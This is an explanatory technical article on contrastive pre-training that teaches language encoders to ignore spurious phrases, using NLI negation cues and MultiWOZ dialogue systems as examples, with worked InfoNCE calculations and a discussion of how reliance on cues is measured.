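# Contrastive pre-training against spurious cues in text

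## What is a spurious cue in text, and what would it mean to ignore one?

Contrastive pre-training against spurious cues trains language models to depend less on phrases that happen to accompany a label in the training data but don't determine it. Before learning the task itself, the model receives pairs of texts, one complete and one without the suspect phrases, and learns to treat the two alike. *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method for task-oriented dialogue systems, which exchange messages with a person to help them find a hotel or book a restaurant. The problem is easier to see in a simpler task, natural language inference.

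### The word "not" in natural language inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A program labels each pair "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if neither holds. Most of the work discussed here uses two large English collections. The Stanford corpus, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs and takes its premises from photo captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of speech and writing. In both projects, paid crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label.

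A worker who needs a false sentence quickly can put a "not" into a true one. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI in which the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. For the contradiction, the worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Enough workers did the same that negation is associated with contradiction across the corpus. In *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues counted 58.4 per cent contradictions and 20.0 per cent entailments among SNLI pairs that contain "no", "not" or "n't", although each label makes up a third of the corpus. The association is weaker in MultiNLI, where Williams and colleagues found that 48 per cent of the development examples with negation are contradictions. Some phrases are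 much more strongly associated with one label than "not" is. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every SNLI example with "nobody is" has the label "contradiction".

In this setting, "not" is a spurious cue, meaning a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Many papers call this a "shortcut" or "artefact". Dasgupta and colleagues built sentence pairs that show why the cue is unreliable. For example, the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man" contradicts the hypothesis "The woman is not more cheerful than the man" but entails "The man is not more cheerful than the woman". Both hypotheses contain the same words, including "not", so the label depends on word order.

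Researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, informally call a correlation spurious when a model depends on something that an analyst thinks should not matter, so whether a correlation is spurious can depend on the application. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, are stricter. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label on its own, so every such correlation is spurious. They include even the correlation between "amazing" and praise in film reviews, because a competent reader knows that the word can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They concede that someone who only wants an accurate classifier of real reviews has good reason to use the word.

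On either view, a cue can be spurious and still carry meaning. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) counts a negation as important if removing it changes the correct label. In an example from *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), the premise describes a man on a water board holding a line that a boat seems to be towing. The hypothesis "A man is not sitting still on the water" follows from the premise, but would be false without "not". A model that ignored "not" would fail on this pair, so the aim can only be to stop the model from predicting the label from that word alone. However, a model could ignore a phrase such as "I need to" at the start of a hotel enquiry, because the enquiry means much the same without it.

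### Why training rewards the cue and ordinary tests miss it

Standard training adjusts a model to minimize its average error on the training examples. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that this procedure therefore exploits every correlation in the pooled data and cannot distinguish stable correlations from accidental ones.

The SNLI counts show how much a model can gain by using negation as a cue. The usual measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that gives each of the three labels a probability of one third has a loss of about 1.10. If it learns that pairs with a negation are contradictions 58.4 per cent of the time, entailments 20.0 per cent and neutral the rest, its average loss on those pairs falls to about 0.97, without comparing the two sentences.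 A model that used the meaning of both sentences would do much better, but the negation cue is very easy to learn and available early in training.

Counterexamples could correct the habit if there were enough of them. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes a MultiNLI training set in which only 1,521 of 206,175 examples are entailments that contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A model could get all of these wrong and lose less than one percentage point of training accuracy.

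Collecting more data in the same way does not help either. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simplified model of how people write examples. In the model, there are two labels, and a word occurs equally often with each in unbiased language. The person collecting examples discards a proportion r of those in which the word occurs with the less expected label, and looks for another example instead. Among the remaining examples with the word, the expected label's share is 1/(2 − r), which rises from one half when r is zero to two thirds when r is 0.5. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset. A larger sample makes the skew easier to detect and gives a model stronger evidence for a rule that will fail elsewhere.

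Researchers usually test a trained model by measuring its accuracy on examples held back from training. These examples come from the same workers following the same instructions, so the cue helps predict their labels too. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It chose the right label for 67 per cent of the SNLI test set, while always choosing the most common label would have been right for 34 per cent. A model can therefore score well on a test set while relying heavily on cues to guess the labels.

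Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrate this directly with InferSent, an inference system from 2017. Trained on SNLI alone, it scored 84.8 per cent on the SNLI test set but below 50 per cent on their comparison sentences, and it tended to label comparisons containing "not" as contradictions. They then retrained the same architecture on SNLI and about 40,000 comparison pairs. The new model scored 85.0 per cent on SNLI and nearly 100 per cent on comparison pairs it had not seen. The SNLI scores alone would not have revealed this difference between the models. However, the second model was trained on the same sentence patterns it was tested on, so its near-perfect score does not prove that it handles negation well in general.

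A difference between training and test data is called a distribution shift. Test data are out-of-distribution if they differ from the training data in this way and in-distribution if they don't. Grunenwald and colleagues created shortcuts in collections of book reviews, news articles and film plots, then reversed the link between shortcut and label in the test data. They compared standard training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that penalises a model for using relationships whose strength varies between sources of training data. In all nine of their set-ups, standard training scored higher in-distribution, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, and lower after the reversal, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A complete reversal is probably harsher than most changes a deployed system encounters, but the experiment shows the trade-off clearly. A predictive cue helps for as long as the data stay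 the same, so a model that ignores it will usually do worse on in-distribution test data.

### Encoders, representations and the stages of training

Removing a cue's influence requires some idea of where in the model that influence sits. A text classifier usually has two parts. The encoder turns a text into a vector, that is, a list of numbers of fixed length; in InferSent each sentence becomes 4,096 of them. This vector is the text's representation. A much smaller classification layer then turns the representation into a prediction. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, write the whole model as

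f(x) = F(R(x))

where x is the input, R the encoder and F the classification layer. Whatever F uses about the text has to come through R(x).

Developers train such a model in stages. First, in pre-training, the encoder learns from a large body of general text, without labels for any particular task. BERT, the encoder used in much of the research described here, learned mainly by filling in words that its developers had hidden. An optional second stage, domain-adaptive pre-training, continues this process on text from the field in which the model will be used, such as conversations about hotels and trains. Last, in fine-tuning, the developers add a classification layer and train the model on labelled examples of the task, normally adjusting the encoder too. The model learns to associate "not" with "contradiction" in this last stage, because that is when the labels are introduced. The earlier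 stages matter because they determine which patterns the model can easily learn from the encoder's vectors during fine-tuning.

### Three things that ignoring a phrase can mean

Let x be a text that contains some phrase, and let x′ be the same text without it. In one sense, a model ignores the phrase if its prediction is the same for both texts, so that f(x) = f(x′). Veitch and colleagues define a more general property of this kind, called counterfactual invariance. Let Z be any information that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have read if Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier should make the same prediction for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". Deleting a phrase is a cruder change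 than the one in this definition, because it can also disrupt the grammar or meaning of the remaining text.

A stronger requirement is that the two inputs have the same representation, R(x) = R(x′). The classification layer then receives the same vector for both and must return the same prediction. Identical predictions do not imply identical representations, because the vectors may differ in ways that do not affect the classification layer's output. Training brings the two vectors close together without making them equal, so identical predictions are not guaranteed. A later stage that adjusts the encoder can also move the vectors apart again.

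Ignoring a phrase can also mean that nobody can tell from the model's representation of a text whether the phrase was there. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from those representations. For example, Mendelson and Belinkov trained a probe to predict whether a hypothesis contained any of 27 negative words. If a probe does no better than chance, at least that kind of probe cannot recover the information.

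Even if deleting a phrase leaves a text's representation unchanged, a probe may still be able to guess from the representation whether the phrase was there. Suppose people who write "I need to" mostly want trains. An encoder might give each request the same vector with and without the phrase, and a probe could still guess from the mention of a train that the phrase had probably been there. A representation can also change whenever the phrase is deleted without helping anyone guess whether the phrase is present. Suppose it records only whether the phrase and an unrelated feature, present in half of all texts, are both present or both absent. Deleting the phrase always changes this record, but the record alone doesn't help anyone guess whether the phrase is there. This is possible because recoverability depends on how features occur together across a whole collection of texts, which can't be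 determined by comparing each text with its edited version.

In real models too, a cue can become easier to recover from the representations even as the predictions depend on it less. Mendelson and Belinkov studied BERT models trained to rely less on known cues, among them the overlap in words between premise and hypothesis. On test pairs designed so that overlap would mislead, this training raised one model's accuracy from 38.9 to 75.3 per cent. A probe for overlap also did better on that model's representations than on the ordinary model's, at 93.6 against 88.8 per cent. But in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022), a contrastive method called DCT made several cues harder to recover, though the other methods compared mostly made them easier to recover. Better accuracy on difficult test data is therefore poor evidence that a cue has left the representation.

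### The idea of the method

Yang and colleagues try to change how the model represents text. A dialogue system has to name the right database entries in its replies, and in MultiWOZ, a widely used dialogue dataset, they found that the entry "Cambridge" is much more likely than chance when a request opens with "I need to", though the phrase gives no hint of a place. They therefore pair each training text with a debiased copy, from which they have deleted the phrases they suspect are spurious cues. For example, they pair "I need to find a moderately priced hotel" with "find a moderately priced hotel". During domain-adaptive pre-training, BERT learns to represent the two similarly through a contrastive loss, which rewards similarity within a pair and dissimilarity between texts from different pairs. They then fine-tune the model to choose database entries. They hope the vector that reaches the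 classification layer will reflect the hotel and its price, and very little of how the request began. The method depends on deleting only phrases that don't change what is being requested, since deleting "not", for example, would teach the encoder to represent a sentence and its negation similarly.

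## How can one tell that a model relies on frequent phrases?

Teaching a dialogue system to ignore phrases such as "I need to" is worthwhile only if the system would otherwise depend on them. Yang and colleagues tested for this by training two existing systems on conversations cut down to their most frequent phrases. Because the scores hardly fell, they concluded that the systems use the phrases as shortcuts. The scores do indicate a problem with the data or the systems, but not necessarily that the systems rely on these phrases.

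### How researchers score a dialogue system

MultiWOZ consists of written conversations in which one person asks for a hotel, restaurant, attraction or train and another uses a database to reply. A system trained on it receives the conversation so far, called the dialogue history, and produces the next reply. If the user writes "I need to find a moderately priced hotel", the system should choose a suitable hotel and name it in a fluent sentence. Researchers score the choice and the sentence separately.

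Entity F1 scores the choice of database entries, or entities, such as the name of a hotel or a town. Precision, P, is the proportion of the entities in the system's replies that also occur in the human replies recorded in the dataset. Recall, R, is the proportion of the entities in the human replies that the system also names. The score combines the two:

Entity F1 = 100 × 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a system names three entities, the human reply names two, and only one entity appears in both. Then P is 1/3, R is 1/2 and the score is 40. BLEU scores the wording by counting how many short runs of words in the system's reply also occur in the human one. Higher is better for both scores. Both count only the recorded reply as correct, so a system gets no credit for recommending a different but equally suitable hotel.

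### Training on the phrases alone

Yang and colleagues tested SimpleTOD, which is built on the language model GPT-2, and GLMP, which uses an older type of network and copies entities from the database. They trained one version of each model on full dialogue histories and another on histories that kept only frequent phrases, which reduced the hotel request above to "I need to".

| System | Training input | Entity F1 | BLEU |
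|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleTOD | Full history | 35.80 | 20.20 |
| SimpleTOD | Frequent phrases only | 34.33 | 19.63 |
| GLMP | Full history | 33.79 | 6.22 |
| GLMP | Frequent phrases only | 32.68 | 6.18 |

Without the rest of the history, Entity F1 fell by 1.47 points for SimpleTOD and 1.11 for GLMP, or 3 to 4 per cent of their scores. Yang and colleagues also read the frequent phrases and judged that 87 per cent carry little meaning, such as "I'm looking for", "I would like", "I don't care" and "That is all". They inferred that MultiWOZ contains shortcuts and that the systems had learned to exploit them.

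### Why similar scores do not settle the matter

This kind of test is known as a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*: choose a part of the input, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch and test it on the reduced examples. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier is another example. If the new model does well, the dataset can be solved in a way its makers did not intend. But a model that receives the whole input may solve the task differently. Total scores would not reveal this, because two dialogue systems can both score about 35 while getting different requests right.

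Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model given both the premise and the hypothesis uses the premise. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SNLI. It labelled 70 per cent of the test examples correctly from the hypothesis alone and 91 per cent with the premise as well. They then chose test examples that a simple model had labelled correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or from the words and short phrases in both sentences. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, without changing the hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, which contradicts the original premise that she is walking an ox through a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her across the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

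A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer before and after the edit, so it would get the edited example wrong whenever it had got the original right. The full-input RoBERTa model labelled about 73 per cent of the 300 edited SNLI examples correctly. It did worst when the label changed from neutral to entailment, at 42 per cent, and best when it changed from contradiction to entailment, at 90 per cent. A simple classifier that used only words and short phrases from both sentences labelled 16 per cent correctly. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a successful partial-input baseline is a sign that a model trained on the full data might be ignoring the context, but not proof that it is. They accept that cues still overrode the context in some of their examples.

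The dialogue result is more worrying than the SNLI result in one respect. Adding the premise raised SNLI accuracy by 21 percentage points, but adding the rest of the dialogue history raised Entity F1 by less than 1.5 points. The content of a request therefore barely improves SimpleTOD and GLMP's choice of entities. The scoring may be part of the reason, because when several hotels suit a request, the model cannot tell from it which one the human recommended.

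Another possible reason is that a few entities dominate the replies. Yang and colleagues found that ten of them account for about 64 per cent of all entity occurrences in MultiWOZ. A system that named only those ten could achieve a recall of 64 per cent, far more than it would need to score 34 to 36. If a system mostly names common entities, it will score about the same with or without the rest of the request, and its answers need not depend on "I need to" either. Training a third version of each system without any history would show how well such guessing works, but the comparison includes only two versions. Similarly, the finding that "Cambridge" is much more likely than chance after "I need to" links the phrase to the entity only if "Cambridge" is less common after other openings. Yang and colleagues treat the skew as a separate problem, which they address by removing easy training examples.

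The frequent phrases may also contain real information. Yang and colleagues count 13 per cent of them as meaningful. If each phrase in a history independently had that chance of being meaningful, a history with ten of them would contain at least one meaningful phrase about 75 per cent of the time. Some of the supposedly empty phrases can also guide a reply. A user who writes "I don't care" has no preference about the price or area just mentioned, and one who writes "That is all" probably needs no further entity. A system that uses these phrases is reading the request correctly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding frequent phrases may remove useful information.

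A poor score on the phrases would not have shown that the systems avoid spurious cues either. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI. If the premise contains A, for example, then B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. Neither code word predicts the label by itself, so a model must see both sentences to use them. Such a model can label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

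The unaltered data contained a milder case. A BERT classifier labelled 70.1 per cent of examples correctly from the hypothesis alone, and 74.6 per cent when it also received the last noun of the premise, often an uninformative word such as "camera". A dialogue system could similarly learn to answer "Cambridge" when "I need to" occurs together with "train". Training on frequent phrases would not reveal this reliance if none of them contains "train".

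### Removing a cue from a trained model's input

A more direct test leaves the trained model alone and changes its input. With x and x′ again standing for a text with and without the cue, and y for the answer that the cue predicts, the effect of removing the cue is

Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

where p is the probability that the model gives to y. To test SimpleTOD, for instance, one could take requests that begin with "I need to", delete those words and record whether the probability of "Cambridge" falls. One could also insert the phrase into requests that lack it and see whether the probability rises. Deleting any three words might disturb the system, so the effect should be larger than that of deleting other phrases of the same length. Yang and colleagues later tested systems on reworded requests, which comes closer to this, but rewording changes many words at once.

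A model may also depend on a cue without giving the answer that the cue predicts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines language models that judge where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. The test moves one cue within the record of the attempt without moving the error. It measures both the judges' accuracy and whether their answers follow the cue, because moving the cue can make a judge wrong without drawing its answer to the new position. In the dialogue case, deleting "I need to" might make the choice of hotel worse without changing the probability of "Cambridge".

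In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the removal test for text classifiers. They gave the language model GPT-4o unlabelled examples from MultiNLI and asked it for superficial patterns that might predict the label. It wrote each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. A statistical filter reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns, each associated with one label in two separate portions of the data. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The program checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used by a classifier if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

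By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points on average. Removing word overlap between the two sentences lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, depending on the definition of overlap. The two classifiers differed on three patterns associated with contradiction. One combines a word such as "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by 6.8 points but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa's. Both models had learned from the same data, so one could not have told from the correlation in the data which of them used the pattern.

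Ravuru and Srivastava make the same point with the pattern of "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of contradiction are ten times as high with this pattern as without it, the strongest of the ten associations, yet neither classifier passed their threshold for using it. The evidence is much weaker here because they had only 27 pairs of original and edited examples, against 421 for negation. The average drop was 7.4 points, almost as large as for negation, and a test on so few pairs can easily miss a real effect.

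The measured drops may also be too large. When an example contained several of the patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so Δp can include the effects of more than one. Some edits changed the meaning as well. In a check of 50 accepted MultiNLI edits, a human reviewer found five that did not strictly preserve the label, for instance one that changed "never" to "rarely". A classifier should become less confident of a contradiction after such a change. If the probability it assigns to the label fell by 50 points in one edit out of ten, those edits alone would add 5 points to the average drop. Ravuru and Srivastava regard the five cases as borderline, so the true distortion is probably smaller.

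They also tested BERT on two collections of film reviews, where words such as "excellent" and "terrible" strongly predict the label. None of the 13 patterns they could test met their standard, and the average changes were below 1 point. They explain that these words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. However, an edit that preserves the sentiment has to leave other words in the review that express it. The small changes therefore show that BERT did not need those particular words. It may still rely heavily on sentiment words in general.

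### Varying a cue in the training data

Researchers who control the training data can also strengthen a cue and see how the models change. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* to study hallucinations, false or invented statements that a language model presents as fact. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, with details such as birth city, university and employer, and linked surnames to some of these details. They gave each person the detail linked to their surname with probability ρ and otherwise drew it at random. They trained small language models on profiles with different values of ρ and kept everything else the same.

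As ρ rose, the models more often gave the detail linked to the surname when asked about people who were not in the training data. Methods that detect hallucinations from a model's uncertainty or internal activity became less reliable. Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. When the surname cue was strong, these models gave that answer less often and made more mistakes about people in the training data. Since only ρ had changed, the surname correlation must have caused these effects, at least in this artificial setting. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

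Wang and colleagues could not vary the training data of existing large language models, so they looked for an indirect sign of the same problem. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models short factual questions, ten times each, and took each model's most common answer. To measure how closely the people, places and organisations in a question were associated with those in the answer, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. The models were more confident and more consistent when the association was stronger, even when they were wrong. For the two smaller models, hallucination detection methods did little better than guessing on the most strongly associated answers.

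One question was which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery, which is linked about eight times as strongly to "computer scientist" on Wikipedia. The error is consistent with the model answering from her profession, but the link alone can't prove that it did. A direct test would be to delete "computer scientist" from the question, since her name is enough to identify her, and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

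## How does contrastive pre-training teach a model to ignore a phrase?

Yang and colleagues wanted to change how a dialogue system chooses database entries without changing how it writes, so they trained two models separately. GPT-2 writes the reply, BERT chooses the entries, and only BERT goes through contrastive pre-training.

### One model for the words, another for the names

GPT-2 learns from human replies in which placeholders replace the entities. For example, a placeholder for a restaurant name replaces "Davinci Pizzeria." GPT-2 thus learns how to word a recommendation without learning which restaurant to recommend.

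BERT supplies the entity names. To predict the entity at position t of the reply, it reads the dialogue history and the first t − 1 tokens of the reply, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a vector for every token, and the system uses the vector of a marker at the start of the input to represent the whole text. A linear classification layer turns this vector into a probability for each entity in the database and for one extra label, which indicates that the next token is an ordinary word. In use, GPT-2 first writes a complete reply with placeholders. BERT then predicts the entity at each position, and the system replaces each placeholder with the most probable entity.

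BERT's input includes the conversation but not the database records. The model has to learn from the training conversations that a certain name suits a request for a moderately priced hotel, and any phrase that often precedes it in those conversations can become a cue for that name.

Yang and colleagues start from the published version of BERT. For domain-adaptive pre-training, they use a contrastive loss instead of the usual task of filling in hidden words. They train for 20 passes through the data, then fine-tune the version with the lowest validation loss.

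### The contrastive loss

The training examples are pairs. One text, xᵢ, is a full input, consisting of the dialogue history and the reply so far. The other, xᵢ′, is its debiased version. BERT encodes both, and the loss compares the representations by their cosine similarity:

sᵢⱼ = R(xᵢ) · R(xⱼ′) / (‖R(xᵢ)‖ ‖R(xⱼ′)‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a batch of N pairs, the loss for the text xᵢ is

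ℓᵢ = −log pᵢᵢ, where pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)

and the sum runs over all N debiased texts in the batch. Here xᵢ is the anchor and xᵢ′ is its positive. The debiased versions of the other texts are the in-batch negatives, which cost little extra computation because BERT has to encode them anyway as positives for their own anchors. One can read pᵢⱼ as the probability of choosing candidate j when the task is to find the anchor's debiased version among the N candidates. The temperature τ, a positive number that the developers choose, determines how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Training minimizes the average of ℓᵢ over the batch.

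Yang and colleagues adopted this loss, called InfoNCE, from *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021), which used it to make the similarity between two sentences' representations reflect how close the sentences are in meaning. Each pair in *SimCSE* is the same sentence encoded twice. The two vectors differ slightly because BERT randomly switches off a tenth of its internal signals during training, a technique called dropout. The other sentences in the batch serve as negatives.

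Gao and colleagues also tried pairs in which one copy of the sentence was missing words. They measured how well the similarities agreed with human ratings, with 100 being perfect agreement. Dropout alone scored 82.5. Deleting one random word as well reduced the score to 75.9, and deleting 30 per cent of the words reduced it to 68.2. A random deletion often removes a word that matters, and the loss then trains BERT to represent the sentence as if that word made no difference. Yang and colleagues delete selected phrases rather than random words, so these scores do not predict how well their pairs work, but deleting a badly chosen phrase would cause the same kind of damage.

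### One anchor worked by hand

Suppose the anchor is "I need to find a moderately priced hotel" and the batch has three candidates. The similarities below are invented, and the temperature is 0.1.

| Candidate | Similarity | exp(s/τ) | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "find a moderately priced hotel" (positive) | 0.8 | 2,981 | 0.879 | −1.21 |
| "find a cheap guesthouse" (negative) | 0.6 | 403 | 0.119 | 1.19 |
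| "a train to Ely on Friday" (negative) | 0.2 | 7 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The positive has a probability of about 0.88, so the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. The last column shows how fast the loss changes as each similarity rises. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, give the general formulas:

∂ℓᵢ/∂sᵢᵢ = −(1 − pᵢᵢ)/τ and ∂ℓᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ/τ for each negative j

Training changes BERT to lower the loss, so it raises the similarity to the positive, whose gradient is negative, and lowers the similarities to the negatives. The pull towards the positive is as strong as all the pushes away from the negatives combined. The guesthouse request receives 98 per cent of the push because it is the negative most easily confused with the positive. If training raised the similarity to the positive from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowered the similarity to the guesthouse request from 0.6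 to 0.5, the probability of the positive would rise to 0.98, the loss would fall to 0.02, and the pull would weaken from 1.21 to 0.19.

*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) shows that a training step moves the anchor's vector towards the positive and away from a weighted average of the negatives, where the negatives most similar to the anchor get the most weight. BERT's parameters then change so that the vector it produces for the anchor is closer to this new position.

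A higher temperature spreads the push more evenly. At 0.1, the guesthouse request receives 55 times as much as the train request, but at 0.5 only 2.2 times as much. In experiments with images, Wang and Liu found that performance suffered at both extremes. The loss concentrates on the nearest one or two negatives when the temperature is very low, and pushes all negatives equally hard when it is very high. Yang and colleagues list the learning rates and batch sizes they tried but give no temperature, so we can't tell how strongly their training concentrated on the nearest negatives.

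### Why encoding the phrase raises the loss

Yang and colleagues delete "I need to" from all the candidates. The words that identify the positive, such as "moderately priced" and "hotel", also appear in the anchor, so an encoder that uses them well gains nothing from the phrase.

Recording the phrase can also raise the loss. Suppose BERT adds a component for "I need to" to the anchor's vector in the example, at right angles to that vector and to all three candidates. If this component is three quarters as long as the original vector, the new vector is 1.25 times as long as the old one. Each similarity is then divided by 1.25, which gives 0.64, 0.48 and 0.16. The probability of the positive falls from 0.88 to 0.83, and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.19. Shrinking the component lowers the loss again. Such a component raises the loss whenever the positive's similarity to the anchor is higher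 than the average over all candidates, weighted by their probabilities. This may not be true early in training.

Training on pairs in which both texts keep the phrase, as in SimCSE, has the opposite effect. If only some of the texts in a batch contain "I need to", the phrase helps to distinguish the positive from the negatives that lack it, so the loss rewards the encoder for recording it. The encoder learns to ignore the phrase only when deletion makes it useless for matching, because the loss itself does not specify what to ignore.

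A phrase can still help an encoder that has not yet learned to use the other words well. If people who write "I need to" mostly want trains, the encoder could take the phrase as a hint of a train request and move the anchor closer to the debiased train requests, which would often help it find the positive. This advantage disappears once the encoder reliably represents the train itself, but the loss does not prevent the encoder from using the hint until then.

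The pressure to drop the phrase also depends on the negatives. Suppose the anchor without the phrase component had a similarity of 1 to its positive and 0.2 to both negatives. The loss would be 0.0007, and adding the same component would raise it to only 0.003. The loss depends on how much more similar the anchor is to its positive than to the negatives, so it can be almost zero while the anchor and its positive still have clearly different vectors. If most other texts in a batch are about unrelated topics, BERT can match the pairs and still encode how the request began.

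### Why the model needs negatives

A simpler loss that only rewards similarity between the two texts of a pair is not enough, because BERT could minimize it by giving every text the same vector. It would then ignore "I need to", but also the hotel, the price and everything else. Researchers call this failure collapse.

InfoNCE penalizes collapse. If all vectors are equal, every candidate has probability 1/N and the loss is log N, or 1.10 for the three candidates above and 3.47 for a batch of 32. To lower the loss, BERT must keep enough information to distinguish the requests in the batch. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes ways to prevent collapse without negatives, such as penalizing redundancy between the vector's components.

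The pull within pairs is just as necessary. Gao and colleagues made the two vectors in each pair exactly equal, so that only the push could change anything. Switching dropout off reduced the score from 82.5 to 71.1, and applying identical dropout to both copies reduced it to 43.6. In both cases training spread the sentences more evenly over the available directions, but sentences with similar meanings moved farther apart.

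### What a pair shares and what it does not

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training of this kind keeps everything that the two members of a pair share and discards everything that varies between them. They describe each observation as the product of two sets of hidden variables. Content, c, is the same in both members of a pair, and style, u, may differ:

x = G(c, u) and x′ = G(c, u′)

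In the dialogue example, the content would be the request and the style would include whether it opens with "I need to". The theorem allows content and style to depend on each other. It needs to do so to be relevant here, because the phrase is a cue only if it goes together with particular requests. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make these assumptions:

- The members of a pair have identical content, and each time a random subset of the style variables changes.
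- G is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an observation determines its content and style completely.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and practically every combination of their values can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and when it does, it can take any value in a region around its old one.

The encoder R may be any smooth function whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, with as many outputs as there are content variables. Suppose that it minimizes

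E‖R(x) − R(x′)‖² − H(R(x))

The first term is the average squared distance between the two representations in a pair. H is the entropy of the representations, which increases as they fill the available space more evenly. The theorem is that R(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. Anyone who knew h could recover the content exactly from the representation, and two observations with the same content get the same representation whatever their style.

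The proof has three steps. First, an encoder can achieve the minimum by ignoring style, which makes the first term zero, and rescaling the content so that its outputs fill the space evenly, which maximizes the entropy. Second, any other encoder that achieves the minimum must do equally well on both terms, so it must give both members of a pair the same vector. If it depended on a style variable anywhere, some pairs would differ in that variable and get different vectors, so it must depend on content alone. Third, von Kügelgen and colleagues show that such an encoder can fill the whole space evenly only if it is an invertible function of the content.

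As the number of negatives grows without limit, minimizing InfoNCE amounts to reducing the distances within pairs while raising the entropy. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this by training an encoder with InfoNCE on artificial data with five content and five style variables, then trying to predict the variables from its output. They measured the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing the average. When the variables were independent and all style variables changed in every pair, R² was 1.00 for content and 0.07 for style.

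When style depended on content, R² was still 0.99 for content but rose to 0.80 for style. A representation that contains only content can still be used to predict style that depends on it, but this may not explain the whole rise. In another test, content variables were correlated only with each other, style variables were correlated only with each other, and each style variable changed in three quarters of the pairs. R² for style was already 0.37 in that test, which suggests that the encoder had kept some style.

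### How well phrase deletion fits the theorem

Deleting a phrase satisfies the assumption of identical content almost by definition, because content means whatever the two texts share. If Yang and colleagues delete "I don't care", the user's indifference to price counts as style, and training pushes the model to discard it even if the system needs it to choose a hotel. Rethmeier and Augenstein (2021), in *A Primer on Contrastive Pretraining in Language Processing*, regard this as a basic difficulty of making text pairs automatically, since a single token can reverse the meaning of a sentence. By contrast, a developer can usually crop or recolour a photograph without changing what it depicts.

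The loss rewards BERT for recording any cue that stays in both texts, as if it were content. If Yang and colleagues delete "I need to" but not "I need a", then "I need a" still helps BERT match an anchor with its positive. The same is true of other kinds of cue, such as the name of a town in an earlier turn of the conversation. The method can therefore make BERT ignore only the phrases that its developers think to delete, and it may strengthen BERT's representation of the remaining cues.

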